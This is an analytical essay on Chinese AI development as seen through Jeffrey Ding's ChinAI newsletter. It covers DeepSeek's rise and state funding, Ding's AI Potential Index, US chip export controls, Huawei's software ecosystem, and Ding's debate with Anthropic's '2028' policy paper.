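Ding translated the piece as an example of how a techno-nationalist blogger saw the race, and pointed out its flaws. He could not confirm the claim that at most 15% of Chinese companies had adopted AI. He also found it odd that Jinduan counted the video company Kuaishou but not ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Leaving out ByteDance makes the Chinese total too low, but one company could hardly account for a gap of 4.7 trillion yuan. A bigger problem is that not all capital expenditure goes to AI, so the ratio is only a rough guide to AI investment.

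The Jinduan article's use of DeepSeek also undermines its own argument. The article cites the company's sudden success as evidence that export controls mattered little. But if a small company could get so far on a modest budget, the giants' low spending mattered less too. Liang had told Chinese media that the bans on advanced chips were DeepSeek's problem, and that money never had been.

A reader of the newsletter offered a simpler explanation: Chinese consumers rarely pay for subscriptions and Chinese businesses are slow to adopt new technology, so heavy investment makes no business sense. Tencent's behaviour fits this explanation well. A company working mainly for a national plan would have been under pressure to build data centres even at a loss, but Tencent gave much of its cash to shareholders and creditors.

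The giants have invested more since then. *In-Depth* (Liu and Guan, 2025), a Caixin report published shortly before the ChinAI issue, described Alibaba and Tencent as entering a new phase of investment. According to The Next Web's *China's Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round*, Tencent spent 18 billion yuan on AI in 2025 and plans to double that in 2026. Even the doubled figure would be only about a fifth of what Tencent spent on buybacks, dividends and debt in 2024.

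### How DeepSeek became a champion

DeepSeek was not on any of the early lists. It grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou, and before December 2024 people in China's AI community rarely mentioned it, according to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek: The View from China* (2025). In January 2025 it released R1, a model that matched OpenAI's o1 from a few months earlier. The final training run of R1's predecessor had cost only $6 million, according to DeepSeek.

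Ding had not expected this either. Speaking of China's ability to make cutting-edge breakthroughs, he told Gordon, "A lot of us, including myself, got this wrong". His doubts about the official champions proved more accurate than his doubts about Chinese capabilities.

Some Chinese writers credited the political system for DeepSeek's success. ChinAI's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?* (issue 308) covers a *Beijing Cultural Review* editorial that presented DeepSeek as evidence that "innovation is not determined by volume of capital" and praised the socialist system behind the company. Ding found some of the editorial's comparisons "overly crude". The praise also fits awkwardly with DeepSeek's finances, because a hedge fund's profits had paid for its research.

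Official recognition came after DeepSeek had succeeded. In February 2025 its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended Xi Jinping's meeting with private business leaders. Telecom companies then promoted DeepSeek's models, followed by technology and consumer companies and finally local officials.

State money came a year later. DeepSeek began to look for outside investors in April 2026 because it needed funds to train larger models and to keep and recruit researchers, according to insiders quoted in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*. An article that ChinAI previewed in mid-2026 is about why young AI researchers, including a developer of DeepSeek-V2, were moving to the big technology companies.

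DeepSeek's reported valuation rose from $10 billion in mid-April to between $45 billion and $50 billion by May 6 (Fortune, 2026). The lead investor was the Big Fund, a state fund that finances China's largest chipmakers. It had never publicly invested in a Chinese developer of large language models before, according to ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026). In June, The Information reported that DeepSeek had raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a valuation above $50 billion.

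DeepSeek released its V4 model during those weeks. In *DeepSeek's latest model underwhelms* (2026), Trivium China judged that V4 clearly lagged the leading American models and might not beat its domestic competitors, though it worked more closely with Huawei's chips. Performance alone does not explain why DeepSeek's valuation rose more than fourfold.

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepSeek as "partially state-owned" and without a conventional business model. It argues that the company's valuation rests on its reputation as a national champion and on the expectation that the state will support it. Ding devoted two issues of the newsletter to DeepSeek within three weeks, *DeepSeek as Road Builder* (issue 356) and *DeepSeek's "Huawei-like" Mission in AI* (issue 359).

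"Partially state-owned" does not mean state-controlled. According to ETO, institutional investors, including the government, provided 30 billion yuan, and Liang kept full voting control. At the reported valuation, these institutions together would own less than 9% of the company. WireScreen (2026), a data company that examined Chinese corporate filings, puts Liang's economic interest in DeepSeek's Hangzhou company at 81.6%.

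Even a small state holding can bring large benefits. A Beijing researcher told China Daily that state-backed investors increasingly offer computing power and data as well as capital. But a state holding can also put off foreign customers and governments. Graylin and colleagues found that both central and local governments were seeking shares in start-ups, and that companies with plans to expand abroad often resisted. DigiChina had warned in 2019 that membership of the national AI team might hurt companies in advanced markets.

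### Did the state pick winners?

The science ministry is better judged by whether it chose promising fields and companies from those available. DeepSeek did not exist until 2023, so blaming the ministry for overlooking it would be unfair.

The ministry did not foresee the importance of general-purpose language models. None of the first five platforms was for them, and the closest was iFlytek's work on speech and language. The ministry did better at choosing companies. Gordon reports that by early 2025, the ten highest-ranked language models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models, had all been trained on Alibaba's models. But choosing Alibaba required little foresight, since it was already one of China's largest companies in 2017, and the ministry chose it for smart cities rather than language models.

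MERICS found that Beijing relies on the big technology companies to develop Chinese frameworks, while AI models and applications receive less direct support. Yet Chinese companies have come closest to the United States in models. Slower progress in the areas with more direct support does not prove that the help was wasted, because Beijing has reason to concentrate it where foreign companies are furthest ahead.

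The established giants have backed a wider range of companies than the ministry did. According to WireScreen, Tencent has invested in all five of the leading AI start-ups, including DeepSeek, and Alibaba has invested in three.

The Big Fund backed DeepSeek only after Liang had spent years refusing outside money and had built a model that the whole industry knew. The fund was supporting a proven company, which is easier than finding an unknown one. The decision could still turn out badly if state backing drives away customers abroad or ties DeepSeek to chips that slow its research. DeepSeek reportedly had a serious training failure in mid-2025 while adapting its work to different chips.

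## Chinese assessments of AI capability and the chip bottleneck

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official US advisory body, warned that the United States would probably lose its lead in AI to China within a decade if it did not act. Ding, in *Weaponized Interdependence in Chinese cyberstrategy discussions* (issue 134), quoted the warning as an example of "overhyping China's AI capabilities", though he liked some of the commission's policy ideas. He had argued in written testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that China was far from being an AI superpower about to overtake the United States. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the commission was making a conditional forecast and Ding was mostly describing the present.

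### The AI Potential Index

Ding first tried to measure the gap in his 2018 report. His AI Potential Index estimates a country's share of the world's total AI capability, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ding divided AI development into four drivers and, for each driver, looked up each country's share of the world total on one or more proxy measures. He averaged the measures within each driver, then averaged the four drivers with equal weight.

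| Driver | Proxy measures | China | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production; funding for makers of reprogrammable chips | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | AI experts; presentations at a leading conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial sector | AI companies; investment in 2012–2016; start-up funding in 2017 | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| Index | Average of the four | 17 | 33 |

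China scored about half as high as the United States on the index Ding used. Qi Lu, then Baidu's chief operating officer, believed that China's lead in data would outweigh its deficits elsewhere. Ding tested this with the index and found that data would have to matter over four times as much as each of the other drivers for China to match the American score. By his own figures, however, the multiple is slightly over five.

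Ding called the index a first-cut estimate. The investment figures for 2012 to 2016 are among its least certain inputs, but changing them has little effect on the scores. Ding used an estimate of $2.6 billion for Chinese companies, while another source gave $9.6 billion. Using that other source for both countries raises China's score only to 19 and leaves the American score at 33.

The proxies are a bigger problem. The hardware score reflects how many chips a country makes, although Chinese developers could still buy American ones in 2018. The number of phone users is also a poor guide to how much useful training data a country's AI companies have.

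### What Chinese legislators heard

Also in 2018, Tan Tieniu, a professor of computer vision and deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gave a lecture on AI to the standing committee of China's legislature. ChinAI published part of it in English, and its translators then finished the translation for DigiChina. Tan (2018), in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, said the outlook was promising but "the gaps are not small".

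Tan cited a count by CAICT and the consulting firm Gartner that found 1,040 AI companies in China, second only to the 2,039 in the United States. China also published the most AI papers, but it ranked only 34th by field-weighted citation impact, which compares a paper's citations with the average for similar work. The academy's search for high-quality papers on topics such as deep learning found 1,325 from the United States and 248 from China. Tan also warned of a bubble, because local governments and investors had "swarmed like bees" into AI after a computer program beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016.

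Ding made a similar point about citations three years later. Stanford's 2021 AI Index reported that China had overtaken the United States in citations of AI journal articles, and the press covered the finding widely. Ding gave this little weight because a country can collect many citations by publishing a lot of derivative research. In the same index, China was far behind the United States and the European Union in field-weighted impact and in conference papers, which matter more than journals in AI.

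Tan's lecture is weaker Chinese support for Ding's view than it appears, because part of it is circular. Tan told the legislators that, according to a 2018 University of Oxford report, China's AI capabilities were roughly half those of the United States. That estimate almost certainly came from Ding's index, so citing the lecture to confirm the index counts the same estimate twice.

Another of Tan's comparisons is doubtful. He cited LinkedIn data that put the number of AI professionals in the United States at 17 times China's, but by the figures in Ding's report it was only twice China's. Tan also had a reason to stress the gaps, because he wanted the state to build a new centre for basic AI research.

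But other Chinese experts were just as gloomy. At an AI award ceremony in Suzhou in December 2018, according to DigiChina, the president of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence said that everyone mainly wanted to discuss the country's shortcomings. Deep learning researchers could usually name only one major recent contribution from a laboratory in China, a 2015 training technique called residual networks, and it came from Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing. The investor Kai-Fu Lee didn't think this mattered much, arguing that the fundamental breakthrough had already happened and that success now depended on applying it.

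CAICT took the more worried view of deep learning frameworks. In a paper that CSET translated as *White Paper on AI Framework Development (2022)*, the think tank called frameworks "the operating systems for the intelligent economy era" and described Chinese applications of Baidu's PaddlePaddle and Huawei's MindSpore in detail. The comparison was uncomfortable because China had spent decades trying to replace Windows without producing a credible competitor. But the most popular American frameworks are open source, so a developer who has downloaded one can keep using it after a ban, whereas chips are much harder to replace.

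### Nine segments of the chip supply chain

In 2018, the US government banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecom equipment maker that relied on their parts. Tan saw the ban as a warning and urged China to build "independent and controllable" technology.

Issue 134 recommended an article by Suny Li that examined how far China was from this goal in chips. Li divided the supply chain into three phases with three segments each:

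- **Design:** the software that engineers use to draw up chips, ready-made circuit designs that they license (known as IP), and chip design itself.
- **Manufacturing:** equipment, processing and materials.
- **Packaging and testing:** packaging design, packaging the product, and testing the chips.

Li then listed the top ten companies in each segment. In IP, the only one from mainland China was Verisilicon, with 1.8% of the market. Because a chip has to pass through every segment of the chain, a foreign government can stop production by controlling just one.

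Even some Chinese AI chip start-ups depended on American technology. DigiChina reports that Horizon Robotics, often called the "Intel of China", had built its main processor design on Intel's reprogrammable chips. When the American company Xilinx bought the Beijing start-up DeePhi in 2018, many Chinese internet users were indignant that their government had not intervened. Several bloggers replied that intervening would have been pointless, since all of DeePhi's processors relied on Xilinx technology.

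In the feature translation in issue 134, Xu Xiujun, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, proposed that China gain hubs of its own in global networks as an alternative to self-sufficiency. Xu drew on an American theory that countries controlling such hubs can spy on other countries or cut them off. Xu wanted China to be able to deter the United States from using a chokepoint by threatening to retaliate.

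### Export controls

On October 7, 2022, the US government announced export controls that targeted China's chip bottleneck. According to *The United States Announces Export Controls* (2023), a summary in an international law journal, the controls restricted China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make them. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains that the controls stopped designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China.

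In *Sour or Sweet Grapes?* (issue 280), Ding (2024) called the American approach to the "chip war" unstrategic. He has argued that export controls could speed up China's development of its own advanced chips and lead suppliers to reorganise in ways that weaken later controls. He thinks these drawbacks matter more if AI takes a decade or longer to affect national power.

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, makes the opposite case in its policy paper *2028* (2026). *2028* cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. China cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, or make enough high-bandwidth memory. Anthropic also points out that Beijing was already spending heavily on chips before 2022, so export controls did not cause that effort.

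This last argument is only half convincing. State money was available, but Chinese AI companies had little reason to buy domestic chips while they could get better ones from Nvidia. The US government created customers for Huawei by cutting off that supply. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) found that the controls coincided with faster Chinese chip production and that some developers had begun to train models on domestic chips. This is only a correlation, and it is compatible with Anthropic's view that Chinese output is still far too small.

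Huawei partly compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* compares a system of 384 Huawei chips with an Nvidia system of 72. Each Huawei chip has about a third of the performance of an Nvidia chip, but the Huawei system has about five times as many, so it is almost twice as fast overall. It also uses more energy, which a buyer with plenty of cheap electricity may accept, but the design needs many chips, and China is short of them. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) likewise found that Chinese hardware was catching up on several measures but expected major bottlenecks to remain.

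Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese laboratories put more effort into efficiency than American ones, largely because of the chip shortage. They use lower-precision numbers to make models cheaper to run, and they train models on the outputs of stronger ones (distillation). By August, Graylin and colleagues considered the shortage "a managed condition rather than a crisis", though engineers were losing time adapting models to domestic chips.

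Enforcement of the export controls also has gaps. A Leiphone article that ETO summarized in mid-2026 reported that big Chinese technology companies were increasingly buying Nvidia's B300 chips directly, though the US government does not allow them to have these chips. Anthropic wants to close such loopholes. Brookings' *Ball game's over* opposes extending the controls to third countries, arguing that this would mainly isolate American companies from the world market.

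### Huawei's alternative to Nvidia's software

Even a company with enough Huawei chips has to get its software to run on them. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and years of existing code depend on it. Huawei's counterpart for its Ascend chips is CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks). Ding devoted issue 361, in mid-2026, to what CANN could do for China's independent computing capacity.

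Huawei's Chinese competitors mostly try to make their chips compatible with Nvidia's CUDA, which lets customers keep their code, but Huawei refused to do so. Sun (2025) quotes a Huawei executive who called an independent CANN, the company's alternative to CUDA, "a long-term strategic decision" while admitting that Huawei's tools lagged behind Nvidia's. He blamed habit for engineers' reluctance to switch. Tom's Hardware's *Fragmented ecosystems and limited supply* also describes technical obstacles, attributing DeepSeek's failed attempt to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips to unstable performance, slow connections between chips and the limitations of CANN.

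Huawei has tried to win developers over. It opened CANN's source code, and in September 2025 it set up a technical steering committee for the software, as announced in Huawei's *Ascend* (2025). ChinaTalk's *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?* describes an adapter that connects PyTorch, the most popular framework, to Huawei's chips. Huawei also supports a common format for moving models between makers' hardware, so a company could train a model on Nvidia chips and run it on Ascend.

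According to Wccftech's *Huawei Ascend 950PR Just Won Over Chinese Customers by Mimicking CUDA*, a new version of Huawei's CANN software, CANN Next, lets developers program in much the same way as in Nvidia's CUDA. Huawei still does not run CUDA code directly, but it has now accepted that most programmers will not learn an entirely different system. Nvidia would keep some influence in China even if China stopped buying its chips, because Huawei would have to keep up with changes to CUDA.

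Huawei has also attracted Chinese suppliers in several of Li's nine segments, including design software, materials and packaging. Huawei's chips still trail on efficiency and performance, according to *Huawei's Ascend AI chip ecosystem scales up* from Tom's Hardware.

### Did Western observers overrate Chinese AI?

In 2019, Ding claimed that Westerners consistently overrated Chinese AI, and the evidence from that time mostly supports him. Tan and the experts in Suzhou described the same weaknesses in basic research, talent and chips.

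The claim has proved a poor guide to what China could achieve. The Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* summarizes Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk to 2.7% by March 2026. In May, Anthropic, which has no incentive to overstate its Chinese competitors' abilities, estimated that the American lead was "at least several months". In December the best Chinese models were still some months behind.

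These two measures conflict less than they seem to, because when leading models all score highly on the same tests, a small difference in scores can correspond to months of work. The March comparison also came before Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company released in April only to selected partners.

China caught up with the United States in AI models while falling far behind in funding, which is a problem for any index that uses investment as a proxy for capability. In 2017, on a narrower measure, Chinese start-ups had raised more than American ones. For 2025, the Stanford index counts $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. Distillation may partly explain China's progress, because it lets a laboratory benefit from research that a richer competitor has paid for, but nobody has established how much it contributed.

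The US commission's warning has not come true so far, since China has come close to the United States without overtaking it. But the warning covers the decade to 2031, and an observer who took it seriously in 2021 would have been less surprised by DeepSeek than one who relied on Ding's index.

### Invention or diffusion

In his later work, Ding focuses less on who builds the best models than on who uses them. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he studied how general-purpose technologies such as electricity spread and found that they took decades to transform economies. Armies also benefited from electricity gradually, and more through communications, transport and logistics than through new weapons. If AI follows this pattern, a lead of several months in developing models will matter much less than the ability to spread them across thousands of ordinary businesses.

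Ding believes that China is weak at AI adoption. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (issue 360), Ding (2026) points out that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, even though China has strong cloud companies such as Alibaba. Cloud use is a reasonable proxy for AI adoption because most businesses would get AI through the cloud, but it does not measure adoption directly.

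For an article that ChinAI featured in 2025, the technology site TMTPost interviewed developers, community moderators and investors. It suggested that Chinese customers are so reluctant to pay for AI software because labour is cheap and many industries have not digitized enough to use productivity tools. The video tool Kling earned 70% of its $100 million annual revenue abroad. *The Realities of AI Start-ups in 2025*, the full translation, adds that Chinese consumers are used to free "super apps" that combine many services. However, people who get AI free inside an app they already have may use it a great deal without generating revenue for start-ups.

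Another objection to Ding's view, besides Sheehan's more favourable assessment of China's record, is that AI may spread much faster than electricity did. Anthropic expects a government to be able to field a new military capability in "weeks, not years". Ding replies that the company's source is a discussion of weapons development in Ukraine, and that observers have exaggerated AI's role in drones there.

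A reader of issue 360 who admired Ding's book thought he had been too dismissive of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. Ding had conceded that this could make AI different, but cited as a reason for doubt an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output, and had to reorganise their work around designing tasks and feedback for AI agents. Ding concluded that a whole economy would need a long time to make such adjustments.

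His example is less reassuring than he suggests. The team adapted and ended up with a product that no person had coded. AI agents can do some of the work of adopting AI, unlike electricity, which could not help a factory owner redesign the factory. Hospitals and armies will still adopt AI more slowly than a three-person software team, but historical averages may be a poor guide to how much more slowly.

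### The dispute with Anthropic

Issue 360 was Ding's response to Anthropic's 2028 paper, published twelve days earlier. The paper presents two scenarios. In one, the US government tightens chip controls and disrupts distillation, and American companies secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the other, it does neither, Chinese laboratories catch up, and authoritarian governments help set the rules for AI. Anthropic fears automated repression, a shift in military power, and a close race that would tempt everyone to cut corners on safety.

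Ding compared the paper to religious dogma and questioned seven of its assumptions. He objected that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted transformative AI for 2026 or 2027 and that the company had since moved the date to 2028. The objection is unfair because the paper's forecast is for such systems "to have arrived" by 2028, which allows for arrival in 2027.

His argument was stronger when he rejected the idea that the world's AI must be either American or Chinese. The American search company Perplexity, for example, offers its subscribers a model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot. An American lead also does not guarantee that AI will be safe or democratic, and tighter chip controls could make it harder to cooperate with China on safety.

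Ding's answers on other points were weaker. He questioned whether Anthropic was entitled to complain about distillation after settling a book piracy case for $1.5 billion, but the settlement has no bearing on whether Chinese laboratories depend on distillation. He also conceded "some validity" to the claim that Beijing would have had early access to a Chinese equivalent of Mythos, because Chinese rules on reporting software vulnerabilities might require a laboratory to share what it found.

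The Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily was angrier but less specific. Its article *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) set aside the merits of the proposals and objected that a technology company was advising the US government on how to contain China. Anthropic stands to gain from restrictions on its competitors, which is a reason to check its evidence. But some of that evidence comes from Chinese executives, who told interviewers that they were short of chips.

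Both sides accept that adoption matters, and Anthropic even warns that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster. They disagree about timing. If AI transforms economies and armies within two or three years, a temporary shortage of chips could be decisive, even if China has its own by the late 2030s. If that transformation takes decades, the United States would be giving up long-term influence over China's chip supply for a short-lived advantage.

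### An accurate translation of a wrong number

The TMTPost article also reported that Chinese AI companies had raised 597 billion yuan ($82 billion) in 938 funding rounds in the first half of 2025. A ChinAI reader checked CB Insights, the data company that the article cited, and found a figure of $1.9 billion. Another data provider, ITjuzi, had counted 45 billion yuan from the start of the year to September 22. The reader then checked the Chinese original and found that the translator had copied the 597 billion yuan figure correctly.

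Later data also rule out a half-year total of 597 billion yuan in 2025. *Chinese AI Draws More Funding in Six Months Than All of 2025* (Hu, 2026) reports that, by ITjuzi's count, funding topped 300 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

The mistake would have misled readers about a central question in the article, since $82 billion would have meant a funding boom rather than a struggling start-up scene. It does not discredit what the developers said about their customers, because they had first-hand knowledge. But checking a translation against the original will not catch an error that the Chinese journalist made.
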